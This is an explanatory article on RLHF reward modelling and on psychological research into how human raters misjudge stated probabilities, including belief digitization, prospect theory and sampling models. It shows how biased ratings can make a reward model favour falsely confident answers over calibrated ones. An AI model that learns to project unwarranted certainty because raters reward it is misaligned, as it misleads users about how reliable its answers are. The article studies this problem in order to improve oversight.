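# How human raters misjudge probabilistic answers, and how reward learning can allow for it

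## What is a probabilistic answer, and how does a rating of it become a reward?

Companies train AI assistants partly on the judgments of raters, people who compare or score a model's answers. People ask many questions that a model can't answer with certainty, such as which of two illnesses fits a set of symptoms, how old an undated letter is, or who will win an election. A good reply to such a question conveys how uncertain it is. How the trained model handles uncertainty depends partly on whether raters favor these replies or ones that merely sound sure.

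A probabilistic answer conveys uncertainty. The simplest kind contains a hedge, which is wording that expresses doubt, such as "I think" or "perhaps". For the undated letter, "perhaps 1924" is a hedged answer, and the reader has to guess how much doubt "perhaps" expresses. An answer can instead state a probability, such as "80% likely to be from the 1920s"; give a range, such as "1920 to 1930"; or list several possibilities, with or without a weight on each, such as "1924 or possibly 1931". Widening the range to "1900 to 1950" makes it safer but less useful, and psychologists call this width the graininess of an estimate. "I don't know" is the limiting case because it conveys only doubt. An answer can also contain a strengthener, as in "I'm sure it was 1924", or be a plain statement with no wording about certainty, as in "1924".

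### From two answers to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. An engineer ordinarily writes the rule that produces the reward, but nobody knows how to write one for a quality like helpfulness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead gets the rule from people's judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring a program's goal from comparisons between behaviours.

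The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes the recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers start from a language model that has only learned to continue text, and train it on questions paired with good answers until it answers questions. Then they collect comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The winning answer mentions Rayleigh scattering, while the losing one ends with "it's basically just physics". A rater is right to mark down the second answer for being vague, but a rater in a hurry may mistake a stated 70%, which is precise, for the same kind of vagueness.

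Raters often record more than which answer they prefer. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used in its early work. Developers usually reduce these ratings to a binary label, chosen or rejected, before training on them. The chosen answer is only the one the rater preferred of the two shown, and both may be wrong.

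The developers use these pairs to train a reward model, usually a copy of the same language model with an added layer that outputs a single number for any answer. In the last step, the language model generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much during this step. Humans don't need to look at the individual answers because the reward model's scores replace their ratings.

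Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. In AI feedback, another model compares the answers. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer without using anyone's preferences, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains. Lambert's *Lecture 7* puts the cost of a human comparison at $1 to $10 or more, against less than a cent for an AI one, and reports that AI feedback has become the default. But people are still involved. Lambert also says that leading labs still use human preference data and guard it as a competitive advantage. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which has two authors at Anthropic, gives human feedback "a central role" in current training. Some applications ask users which of two answers is better, or offer a thumbs up and down, and their makers may train on the results.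 *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement", and counts AI-feedback methods among those that human judgment informs. The exact mix behind the latest models is not public. Automatic checks also don't solve the problem with probabilities, because a program can mark an answer right or wrong but can't tell from a single question whether 70% was the right probability to attach to it.

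### What the formula assumes about the rater

To get from choices to scores, a developer needs a theory of how people choose. The usual one goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 gave each item a positive strength and set the chance that a judge prefers one of two items equal to its share of their combined strength. If one writes the strength of an answer as e^(βr), where r is its reward, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

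P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a probability. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the rater picks the answer with the higher reward. If answer 1 is better by one unit, the rater picks it 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 3, and the figure approaches 100% as β grows without limit. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the formula to any number of options and uses it to interpret many kinds of feedback, from demonstrations to switching a robot off. The paper also derives the formula from a model of a person who settles for a choice that is good enough on average, where a lower standard gives a lower β.

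Training runs the formula backwards. The reward model assigns scores, the formula converts each pair of scores into a probability for the choice that the rater made, and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on one comparison, which is the quantity that training reduces, is minus the logarithm of that probability. With β = 1, a chosen answer that scores two points above its rival costs 0.13, and one that scores two points below costs 2.13. Lambert's version of the formula has no β, which amounts to fixing it at 1: only the product of β and the reward gap matters, so a constant β merely changes the units of reward. (Accounts of RLHF often use the same letter for the weight of the drift penalty, which is a different quantity.)

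The formula idealizes the rater. It represents the rater's judgment of an answer as one number, although Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that this judgment depends on helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's culture and the design of the screen. It also treats mistakes as noise. In this model, the rater errs more often when two answers are close in quality, but never prefers the worse one more than half the time.

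That last assumption is the one that matters for probabilistic answers. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object that a fixed β treats every departure from the true reward as random, whereas cognitive biases push people in a consistent direction. They illustrate this with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem (1983). People read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

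If 60% of raters prefer the worse of two answers, solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the reward gap gives ln(0.6/0.4)/β, or about 0.41/β, in favour of the worse answer. Changing β changes the size of the gap, but no positive value reverses it, and adding more raters of the same kind only makes the estimate more precise. The model cannot represent raters who reliably pick the worse answer, so fitting it to their choices gives that answer the higher reward.

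### What a judge of accuracy would prefer

Calling a rater's preference an error requires a standard other than the preference itself. One such standard is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gave a probability of 70% are correct, and the same holds at other probabilities. Calibration alone is too weak a standard. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving a 30% chance of rain every morning, without looking at the sky.

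The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also penalises that emptiness. For a question with two possible answers, it is the squared difference between the probability stated for one of them and the outcome, which counts as 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

Now take a question where the evidence supports answer A with probability 70% and answer B with probability 30%. Reply 1 is "A". Reply 2 is "70% A, 30% B". If the reader takes reply 1 as certainty, that is, as 100% for A, the losses are these:

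| | Loss if A is right (70% of cases) | Loss if B is right (30% of cases) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1: "A" | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Reply 2: "70% A, 30% B" | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

An ideal judge of long-run accuracy therefore prefers reply 2. The result does not hang on the number 70. If the true chance is p and the reply states q, the expected loss works out as p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is uncertainty that no reply can remove, and the second is the price of stating anything other than p. A rule under which honest reporting earns the best expected score is a proper scoring rule, and some researchers propose to train models on such rules directly. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors on both answers, which doubles every figure in the table.)

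The figure of 0.30 applies only if the reader takes "A" as certain, but "A" is a plain statement with no claim of certainty. If the reader takes it to mean 85%, the expected loss is only 0.23, and if they take it to mean 70%, the loss is the same as for reply 2. So whether a preference for reply 1 is an error depends partly on how people read plain statements.

Reply 2 has the lower loss in the long run, but on any one question where A is right, reply 1 has the lower loss, 0 against 0.09. Suppose a rater with an answer key compares the two replies by Brier score, one question at a time. This rater chooses reply 1 on 70% of questions. Reply 2 wins by 0.51 on the other 30%, which more than offsets reply 1's advantage on the rest, but a binary choice doesn't record the margin. A reward model trained on those choices with β = 1, and unable to predict which questions will come out A, scores reply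 1 higher by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. False certainty therefore earns the higher reward even though the rater understands probability and applies the Brier score correctly. Developers can keep some of the margin. Lambert notes that Meta added a term to the loss for Llama 2 to reflect how strongly raters preferred the winner, and dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains diminished at scale.

### Errors that lean one way

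Raters make mistakes. Shi and colleagues collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items with reliable reference answers, selected so that both people and models would get some wrong. Committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of them. But an error rate doesn't show whether the mistakes lean in one direction. Random errors tend to cancel as data accumulates, so a reward model can tolerate them.

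The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats the other kind of error, systematic error, as a research problem in its own right. *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda, attributes "systematic human error" in training signals to idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, among other things. The institute assumes that the model knows more about the task than its raters do, and that the quality of an output can be known in principle, even if nobody can see it immediately. It asks how to design the rating process so that the model still ends up producing good outputs despite the raters' errors. Reply 2 fits the assumption about quality only loosely, because an answer key can show whether A was right, but checking the 70% takes many questions.

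The 70/30 case shows possible problems with some of the remedies on UK AISI's list. One is to give more weight to ratings the rater feels confident about, which helps only if raters feel less sure when they are wrong. Another builds on the observation that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. UK AISI asks whether AI models show similar signals. In the 70/30 case, judging by crispness would favour Reply 1, which is crisper but worse.

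*AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the institute by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues more broadly that human judgments are critical at every stage of training and supervision, from curating data to auditing finished systems. It names five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification that requires more expertise than the checker has. Ratings of probabilistic answers belong mostly under the first. Psychologists have studied biased judgment for decades, but *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal also by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, concedes that researchers have rarely applied this work to the evaluation of open-ended text.

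The hypothesis is that raters represent probabilities only coarsely, using a few levels such as true, false and unsure. Psychologists have described a similar pattern in everyday reasoning, called belief digitization, in which people treat the most likely possibility as certain and ignore the others. To predict a rater's choice in the 70/30 case, we also need to know which level the rater assigns to 70%. A rater who rounds it up to "true" takes the same message from both replies, so reply 2 earns no credit for its extra information and the choice depends on tone or brevity. A rater who treats anything short of certainty as "unsure" sees reply 2 as similar to "I don't know", and if that rater believes A, reply 1 wins nearly every time. Both raters treat 70% and 75% alike, so a model gains nothing by getting the number right. Asking raters to choose between reply 2 and a bare "I don't know"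 could distinguish the two. A rater who rounds up and believes A should clearly prefer reply 2, while one who treats 70% as "unsure" should hardly care.

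## Do people treat a likely belief as if it were certain?

Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have studied the habit of treating a likely belief as certain, though not in raters. They usually give people a reason to think one possibility is more likely than another, then ask for a prediction that depends on which is true.

Suppose that a furry animal in the distance has a 70% chance of being a rabbit and a 30% chance of being a skunk. Suppose also that 80% of rabbits hop and 2% of skunks do. The chance that this animal will hop is the average of the two rates, weighted by how likely each animal is:

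0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.566

In an example from Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015), *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, someone may correctly report that they are only 70% sure an animal is a rabbit, but ignore the chance that it is a skunk when they use that belief to work out something else. They will then say 80% instead of 57%. Johnson (2017), in the doctoral dissertation *Cognition as Sense-Making*, calls this habit belief digitization.

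### One category at a time

Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross described the pattern in 1994. They showed people colored shapes that different children had supposedly drawn. One set had five triangles, three of them by a child called Bob. When asked who had drawn a new triangle, nearly everyone said Bob, with about 60% confidence. But when people then guessed the new triangle's color, they considered only Bob's drawings. In *Category-based predictions*, Ross and Murphy found that people did the same with short stories, even when the researchers emphasized that the category was uncertain.

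These early studies inferred that people neglect the less likely category because changing it did not change the average answer. Murphy and Ross, in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, later introduced a method that classifies each response, and found that people sometimes combine categories. Murphy, Chen and Ross, in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, used it to estimate how often. In one of their displays, Federico has drawn four striped squares and three black ones, and Cyrus has drawn four black squares. A new square is more likely to be Federico's. Someone who considers only Federico will predict stripes, while someone who considers both children will predict black. In the standard version of the task, between 34% and 47% of responses fitted the combined strategy. Some of those were errors, because people gave the same answer 12% of the time in a control display where combining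 could not produce it. Murphy, Chen and Ross conclude that about a quarter of responses truly combine the categories.

Combined answers rose from 34% to 69% when people wrote down a probability for every child instead of only the most likely one. Telling people the probabilities did not help. Participants who read that a figure was 67% likely to be Jordan's and 33% likely to be Adam's gave combined answers 32% of the time, compared with 47% in the standard version. With only 15 people in each group, that difference could be chance. The result bears directly on probabilistic answers, because someone who reads "70% A, 30% B" is also told the probabilities.

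Murphy and colleagues think that working out a category's probability keeps that category in working memory, where it can influence the next step. Two of their results suggest that attention matters more than rounding a likely belief up to certainty. When two children were equally likely to have drawn a figure, people still based about half their predictions on just one of them, chosen more or less arbitrarily. When the experimenters asked only about the less likely child, 57% of predictions followed that child's drawings. Ten of the 20 participants did this even when they had just given the child almost no chance of having drawn the figure. Eight others never did, and they combined categories in most of their other answers.

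The size of the effect also varies between laboratories. Murphy and colleagues discuss an Australian group that found almost the opposite, with 98% of predictions drawing on several categories at once. That group proposed that people ignore the categories and count, for example, the colors of all the squares on the page. When Murphy and colleagues offered this reasoning as one of several options, people chose it in 4 of 40 responses, single-category reasoning in 18, and the correct combined reasoning in 14. Murphy and colleagues could not explain why the two laboratories' results differed.

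### Snails in a lake

Categories might be a special case, since an animal is either a rabbit or a skunk and never a bit of both. Johnson and colleagues therefore moved to causes. Their participants read about a lake that had lost its sculpin fish and its crayfish. Juga snails cause both losses. Alternatively, the lake might have two other species, scuta snails, which cause the loss of the fish, and aspera snails, which cause the loss of the crayfish. People tend to prefer one cause to two, so most favored the juga snails. The participants then estimated the probability that the lake also had a proliferation of bacteria, which depended on the snails in one of three ways:

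- **Low/low:** bacteria "occasionally" proliferate under either explanation.
- **High/low:** they "usually" proliferate with juga snails and "occasionally" with the other pair.
- **Low/high:** they "occasionally" proliferate with juga snails and "usually" with the other pair.

Anyone who gives some weight to the pair should think bacteria likelier in the low/high condition than in the low/low condition. Anyone who treats the juga snails as certain should give the same answer in both. The average estimates, in percent, were these:

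| | Low/low | High/low | Low/high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: people choose an explanation | 50.7 | 71.7 | 48.5 |
| Experiment 2: people give each explanation a probability | 60.2 | 70.6 | 59.3 |
| Experiment 3A: the text gives about 65% and 35% | 66.0 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Experiment 3B: as 3A, with "about 20%" and "about 80%" added | 34.3 | 64.8 | 48.0 |
| Correct answers for 3B | 20 | 59 | 41 |

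In Experiment 1, the favored explanation, juga snails, moved people's estimate by 21 points, and the other explanation, the pair, did not raise it at all. That would be reasonable if people were 99% sure of the juga snails. But when asked in Experiment 2, they gave the juga snails 66% on average and the pair 34%, and they still ignored the pair on the next page. Johnson's dissertation adds two variants with the same outcome. In one, people preferred an explanation because it made no unverified predictions, and in the other, the text gave the share of affected lakes with each kind of snail.

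Experiment 3A dropped the lost fish and crayfish and stated the chance of each of two snail species. People still ignored the less likely one. Experiment 3B differed only by adding "about 20% of the time" to "occasionally" and "about 80%" to "usually". The less likely snail now raised the estimate by 14 points and the likelier one by 30, a ratio of 0.45, which is not far below the correct 0.54. So people know that the less likely possibility matters. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a full set of numbers lets people treat the question as a math problem and bypass their intuitive way of handling beliefs.

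*Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) is the fullest version of this work and reports eight studies. In these studies, one hypothesis was more plausible than the other because it was simpler, fit the evidence better or was explicitly given a higher probability. Each time, people acknowledged that the weaker hypothesis might be true but ignored it when making predictions. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to a limit on people's ability to simulate outcomes in hypothetical worlds.

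### How strong is the evidence for neglect?

Most of these conclusions rest on finding no difference between two averages, and the expected difference was small. In Experiment 2, the juga snails moved the estimate by about 10 points. With weights of 66% and 34%, the other pair should have moved it by about half as much, or 5 points. Individual answers within each condition had a standard deviation of about 20 points, four times the expected difference.

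Johnson and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. For the low/low and low/high conditions in Experiment 2, the factor was about 10 in favor of no difference. But their test assumed that any real effect was likely to be large, and it is easier to find evidence against a large effect than against one of 5 points. A more demanding analysis compared each participant's estimates with what that participant's own probabilities implied. Its Bayes factor was only 1.43, so the data were barely more probable if people underweighted the pair than if they weighted it correctly. Here the assumption of large effects made it harder to find evidence for digitization, because the shortfall to detect was small. The analysis also needed an estimate of how far apart each person placed "usually" and "occasionally". The average gap was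 9 points with a standard deviation of 38, so for many people "usually" must have come out as less frequent than "occasionally".

The same analysis of Experiment 3A gave a Bayes factor of 786. This is less decisive than it looks, because much of the shortfall behind it comes from the low/high average being 5 points lower than the low/low average, and neither theory predicts a drop.

The vague wording causes a further problem. Without numbers, people in the low/low condition put the chance of bacteria at 51% to 66%, which is strangely high for "occasionally". With "about 20%" in the text, they said 34%. Johnson's dissertation raises the possibility that many people hardly distinguished the two words. If so, even the likelier snail could have little effect, and in Experiment 3A it moved the average by only 5 points. Experiment 3B may have worked because the numbers made the difference between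 the two words clearer, rather than because they made the calculation possible.

*Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction* (Johnson and Hill, 2017) helps to separate these explanations. It described a foreign government that would probably raise public spending but might cut it. Each policy made the US stock market either "likely" or "unlikely" to go up, depending on the condition. Changing "unlikely" to "likely" for the more probable policy raised people's estimate of the chance that the market would go up from 29% to 73%, so they clearly distinguished the two words. The same change for the less probable policy raised the estimate only from 29% to 30%, when the participants' own probabilities implied about 38%. Predictions about individual companies followed the same pattern. So people can neglect the less likely possibility even when the words describing the outcomes differ clearly in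 meaning, although in these studies they gave that possibility only about a 17% chance.

In another of Johnson and Hill's experiments, participants read that analysts saw a 70% chance of higher spending and a 30% chance of lower spending, then predicted the value of a stock index in three months. The policy with the 30% chance had no effect on their predictions. Weighting it properly would have raised the predicted gain from 0.3% to about 1.75%, but participants predicted 0.4%. Johnson and Hill acknowledge an objection: someone asked for a future value may name the most likely one, in which case ignoring the 30% chance is largely correct. They reply that all the participants would have had to read the question that way, and that people who guess repeatedly between a 70% and a 30% option tend to spread their guesses across both. The reply is fair, but a question about probability would have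 given stronger evidence. Self-rated investing experience made no difference, though the participants were online workers, not professional traders.

Most of these analyses leave out people who didn't consistently rate the intended possibility as likelier. Both papers report that including everyone gives similar results.

### Evidence from other tasks

The newest independent evidence comes from economics. Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, asked people to judge an unknown state of the world from a signal that one of two processes had produced. They told participants what each process implied, so participants only had to weight the two predictions. For example, if one process implies an 80% chance and the other 20%, the two were equally likely at the start, and the signal makes the first one 70% likely, then the correct answer is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%, or 62%. Someone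 who picks the process that best fits the signal would answer 80%, and someone who sticks to the starting odds would answer 50%.

The most common rule, used in a third of all answers, was to give full weight to the best-fitting process. Another 12% gave full weight to the worse-fitting one, and Aina and Schneider think this was mostly because people misjudged which fitted better. In 18% of answers people used the starting odds, and only 8% were correct. In a follow-up, Aina and Schneider added a third process whose prediction was the correct answer, but the best-fitting process was still the most popular choice. Giving people the predictions as numbers is therefore not enough to prevent neglect. Unlike the participants in Experiment 3B, who were also given the weights, these participants had to work them out from the signal.

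People also respond to uncertainty in coarse ways other than rounding up. In *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty*, Dewitt, Li and colleagues (2021) told 225 people about two early-warning tests for cancer. In one version, the blood test had been right in 6 of its 7 positive reports and the scan in 4 of its 7 negative ones. For a new patient, the blood test reports cancer and the scan reports none, and nobody will know for years which is right. How accurate should we now think the tests are?

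Both estimates of accuracy should fall slightly. In Dewitt and colleagues' model, the patient has about a 61% chance of cancer. The blood test's new positive result is therefore about 61% likely to be right, which is below its record of 6 in 7. The other test's new negative result is about 39% likely to be right, which is below its record of 4 in 7. Only six people lowered both estimates. A third of the sample raised their estimate for the more accurate test and lowered the other, as if they knew which test was right. Almost another third changed neither. Both of these groups were about 75% sure that the more accurate test was right this time. Those who raised its score said they needed to be 76% sure, on average, before doing so, while those who changed nothing said they needed to be 84% sure. Dewitt and colleagues conclude that both groups saw a choice between acting as if they were certain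 and acting as if they had no information.

These two groups resemble the two raters in the 70/30 case, one of whom reads 70% as "true" and the other as "unsure". Belief digitization alone explains only the first. The evidence for a threshold is tentative because people named their thresholds after answering and may have been justifying their answers. Making no change was also close to correct, since the right reductions were two or three points by a simple tally. Of the 73 people who made no change, 14 said that any change would be negligible.

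### A coarse belief or a coarse use of one?

The experiments suggest that people who think something is 70% likely to be a rabbit still have the 70% in mind, but reason from "it's a rabbit" whenever they need to work something out. In Experiment 2, people came up with 66% and 34% themselves, immediately before making predictions that ignored the 34%. The ratings in Experiment 3A are weaker evidence, because people only had to repeat numbers from the text. Johnson's dissertation is explicit that digitization concerns how people use probabilities. If people could not represent probabilities, a 70% chance of rain would mean nothing to them.

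People also seem to think of some beliefs as matters of degree and others as simply true. In *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief*, Nelson, McGregor and Lombrozo asked 279 students to classify 20 of their own beliefs as either true or true with some probability. On average, the students called 8.7 of them probabilistic, and they were more likely to do so for scientific beliefs than for political, moral or religious ones. They then rated the likelihood of all 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, including those they had called simply true. People can therefore describe a belief in yes-or-no terms and still make a graded judgment about it. Self-classification is an indirect measure, though, and Nelson and her colleagues note that it could partly reflect how comfortable people are with numbers.

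This distinction matters for raters, although none of these experiments asked anyone to rate an answer. Raters with only coarse beliefs would struggle to tell "70% A" from "90% A" even side by side. Raters who have graded beliefs but use them coarsely could tell the two apart and say which was closer to their own view, but they would have trouble when judging an answer required a further step. For example, to judge how useful a reply is when it gives one illness a 70% chance and another 30%, a rater has to imagine what the patient should do in each case. A rater who imagines only the likelier illness will see little value in mentioning the other, even if they agree with both numbers.

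## Which other models of the mind predict similar errors?

Raters might give "70% A, 30% B" little credit for reasons other than treating A as certain. They might care too much about the difference between 95% and 100%, keep only the gist of a number, imagine too few cases, or have a blurred sense of the probability. Psychologists and economists have modeled each of these possibilities.

One small task is enough to compare the models. Suppose a rater reads that A is right with a probability of 55%, 70% or 95%, and accepts the figure. A rater who treats everything above one half as true responds to all three figures in the same way. The other models predict different responses, sometimes opposite ones.

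### A curve for probabilities

Prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. In its later form, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, people don't multiply the value of a prize by its probability p. They multiply it by a decision weight, which for a gamble with a single prize is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. People typically show lower values, which make the curve steep near 0 and 1 and shallow in between. The proposed explanation is that people use impossibility and certainty as reference points, so a change in probability matters less to them the further it is from either one.

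To estimate γ, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble next to seven sure amounts of money, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second set of more closely spaced amounts then narrowed down the gamble's cash value. For a chance to win $100, the median value was $36 at 50%, $52 at 75% and $78 at 95%. Raising the chance from 95% to 100% therefore added $22 to the gamble's value, more than the $16 added by raising it from 50% to 75%. The median γ for gains was 0.61.

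With that value, a probability of 70% has a weight of 0.7^0.61 / (0.7^0.61 + 0.3^0.61)^(1/0.61) = 0.804 / (0.804 + 0.480)^(1/0.61) = 0.804/1.507 = 0.53. The weight is 0.45 for 55%, 0.79 for 95%, and 1 for certainty. Going from 55% to 70% therefore adds only 0.09, while going from 95% to 100% adds 0.21. If raters treat an answer as a bet on being right, and a plain "A" as a sure thing, they will value an honest "95% A" about a fifth less than a plain "A".

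People also favor certainty when nobody states a probability. Tversky and Kahneman offered 156 money managers a choice between a sure $25,000 and a bet on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The bet paid $25,000 for a change below 30 points, nothing for 30 to 35 points, and $75,000 above that. Most (68%) took the sure money. In a second problem, both options paid nothing instead of $25,000 for a change below 30 points, and the other payoffs stayed the same. Removing the same payoff from both options shouldn't affect the choice, but the first option was no longer certain, and 77% now preferred the bet.

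The weights describe choices, not beliefs. A student who values a 95% chance of $100 at $78 may know that 95% means 19 times in 20. The weights also come from choices about money, and people may not judge answers the same way. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, openly make a similar assumption when they build a training method on the curve, and Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, still use the 1992 values as typical of humans. But the curve's shape depends on how people learn the odds. When they learn from experience instead of a description, they tend to underweight rare outcomes, whereas the curve overweights them.

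### Possible, or certain

Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory explains the money managers' choices without a curve. According to the theory, people take in information in two forms at once, a verbatim form with the exact numbers and a gist with the basic meaning. In *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, Reyna (2018) proposes that adults usually rely on the simplest gist that distinguishes their options. For a gamble, the simplest gist consists of categories such as "some money" and "no money", which cover the possible outcomes but not how probable they are.

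In the money managers' first problem, people are then choosing between some money for sure and a bet that gives either some money or none, so they take the sure money. In the second problem, both options might pay nothing, so the categories don't separate them. People have to distinguish more finely, between less money and more money, which favors the bet. Reyna explains the Allais paradox, a 1953 puzzle with the same structure, this way.

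A rater's simplest gist of a stated 55%, 70% or 95% is that A may be right or wrong. If the rater takes a plain "A" to mean that A is certainly right, the rater prefers the plain answer to all three by the same margin. If the rater instead compares "70% A" with "95% A", both fall in the same category, so the rater falls back on "less likely" and "more likely" and prefers 95%, but the size of the gap makes no difference. These predictions come from the theory in its purest form. Reyna also says that people process the exact numbers in parallel, and that these affect how strong a preference is.

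There may be levels between those extremes. *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, which applies the theory to flu vaccines, asks people to rate the risk as none, low, medium or high. A rater who thinks on such a scale might put 55% under "medium" and both 70% and 95% under "high", or put the boundary somewhere else. Such a prediction is hard to prove wrong unless the boundaries are known in advance.

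Reyna claims that people rely more on gist as they grow from childhood to adulthood and as they gain experience in a field. This matters for choosing raters, because experts might be more likely than novices to reduce a probability to its gist. Reyna doesn't consider reliance on gist a defect, because it goes along with healthier decisions, such as avoiding a small risk of disaster.

Much of the evidence comes from a problem in which a disease threatens 600 people. One program saves 200 people for sure. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the sure program. When the same outcomes are expressed as deaths (400 people die for sure, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do), most choose the gamble. In *Fuzzy-trace theory and framing effects in choice* (1991), Reyna and Brainerd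 reported an experiment in which this effect of wording persisted when they removed the numbers from the problem. In *A new intuitionism*, Reyna describes the effect as growing when the numbers are removed. This is hard for prospect theory to explain, because its weighting curve needs probabilities as input.

A sharper test leaves out parts of the gamble. If the contrast between "some" and "none" drives the effect, then the effect should disappear when nothing in the problem mentions "none", and grow when the gamble mentions only that. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested many such variants on 1,697 US adults, using four scenarios. These are the shares who chose the gamble:

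| | Worded as gains | Worded as losses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard problem | 24% | 48% |
| Gamble without its "none" part | 37% | 30% |
| Gamble with only its "none" part | 11% | 82% |
| Both options described in full | 25% | 35% |

The first three rows fit fuzzy-trace theory well, but the last row doesn't. When people read that 200 will be saved and 400 will not, the contrasts between categories cancel out, and all three versions of the theory that DeKay tested predict no effect. DeKay's best model treated "400 people will not be saved" as less bad than "no people will be saved", and DeKay suggests that such theories should become more continuous and less categorical. Prospect theory doesn't explain these variants any better, since it doesn't specify how people interpret a negation or a missing part.

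Another explanation has to do with conversation. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* points out that "200 people are saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400. Some people may take it to mean "at least 200", which would make the sure program better than the gamble. A plain "A" is similarly incomplete.

### A few imagined cases

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue in *One and Done* that people decide from a few mental samples. A sample is a case that someone remembers or imagines, and more likely cases come to mind more often. Their evidence includes answers to questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median guess was close to the best prediction from real baking times, but individual guesses varied about as much as the baking times that were still possible, as if each person had thought of only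 one or two cakes.

Suppose a rater draws three samples and goes with the majority. If each sample favors A with probability p, all three favor A with probability p³, and exactly two do with probability 3p²(1 − p). The chance that the rater backs A is the sum, 3p² − 2p³, which is 57% when the stated probability is 55%, 78% when it is 70%, and 99% when it is 95%.

Each of these raters makes an all-or-nothing judgment, but they don't all agree. When A is 70% likely, about 22% of them side with B. If they choose between an answer that backs A and one that backs B, a Bradley–Terry reward model with β = 1 scores the answer backing A higher by ln(0.784/0.216), or 1.29. The difference is 0.30 when A is 55% likely and 4.92 when A is 95% likely. The reward model therefore recovers differences in probability that can't be seen in any single choice.

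Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected in 2008 that this changes the original theory. One could still say that people who draw 20 samples each reason with probabilities in the way that statistics prescribes, but not if two samples are enough to explain the data. Vul and colleagues reply that a few samples are often enough to act on. When A has a 70% chance of being right, someone who always chooses A is right 70% of the time. By their formula, a person who draws one sample is right 58% of the time, and one who draws three is right 61% of the time. These shortfalls are close to the largest possible, and they shrink as A's chance nears 50% or 100%. Drawing samples also takes time. If a right choice gains as much as a wrong one loses, a single sample is best whenever drawing a sample takes more than a tenth as long as carrying out the choice. Raters who earn a fixed amount per comparison may have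 a similar reason to hurry.

It is less clear that people sample when an answer states the probability. Sampling is a way to estimate unknown odds, and a rater can just read "70%". The sampling model applies more naturally to an answer that says "probably A", or to a rater who must imagine what would happen to a patient who followed the advice.

### A pull toward the middle

A few samples may be enough for a choice, but they are a poor basis for an estimate. Someone who can remember only one throw at a coconut, a hit, would have to conclude that they always hit. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people correct for this by adding a small number b of imaginary hits, and the same number of imaginary misses, before they work out the proportion. (Zhu and colleagues call this number β, but it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.) With b = 1, one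 hit in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3. For N samples, the average estimate is

(Np + b) / (N + 2b)

With three samples and b = 1, this is 0.6p + 0.2. A probability of 55% becomes 53%, 70% becomes 62% and 95% becomes 77%. Small probabilities move up, so 5% becomes 23%. Psychologists have often observed this avoidance of extremes, which they call conservatism. Zhu and colleagues regard it as a sensible allowance for small samples. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* uses their model to explain estimates with the same pattern.

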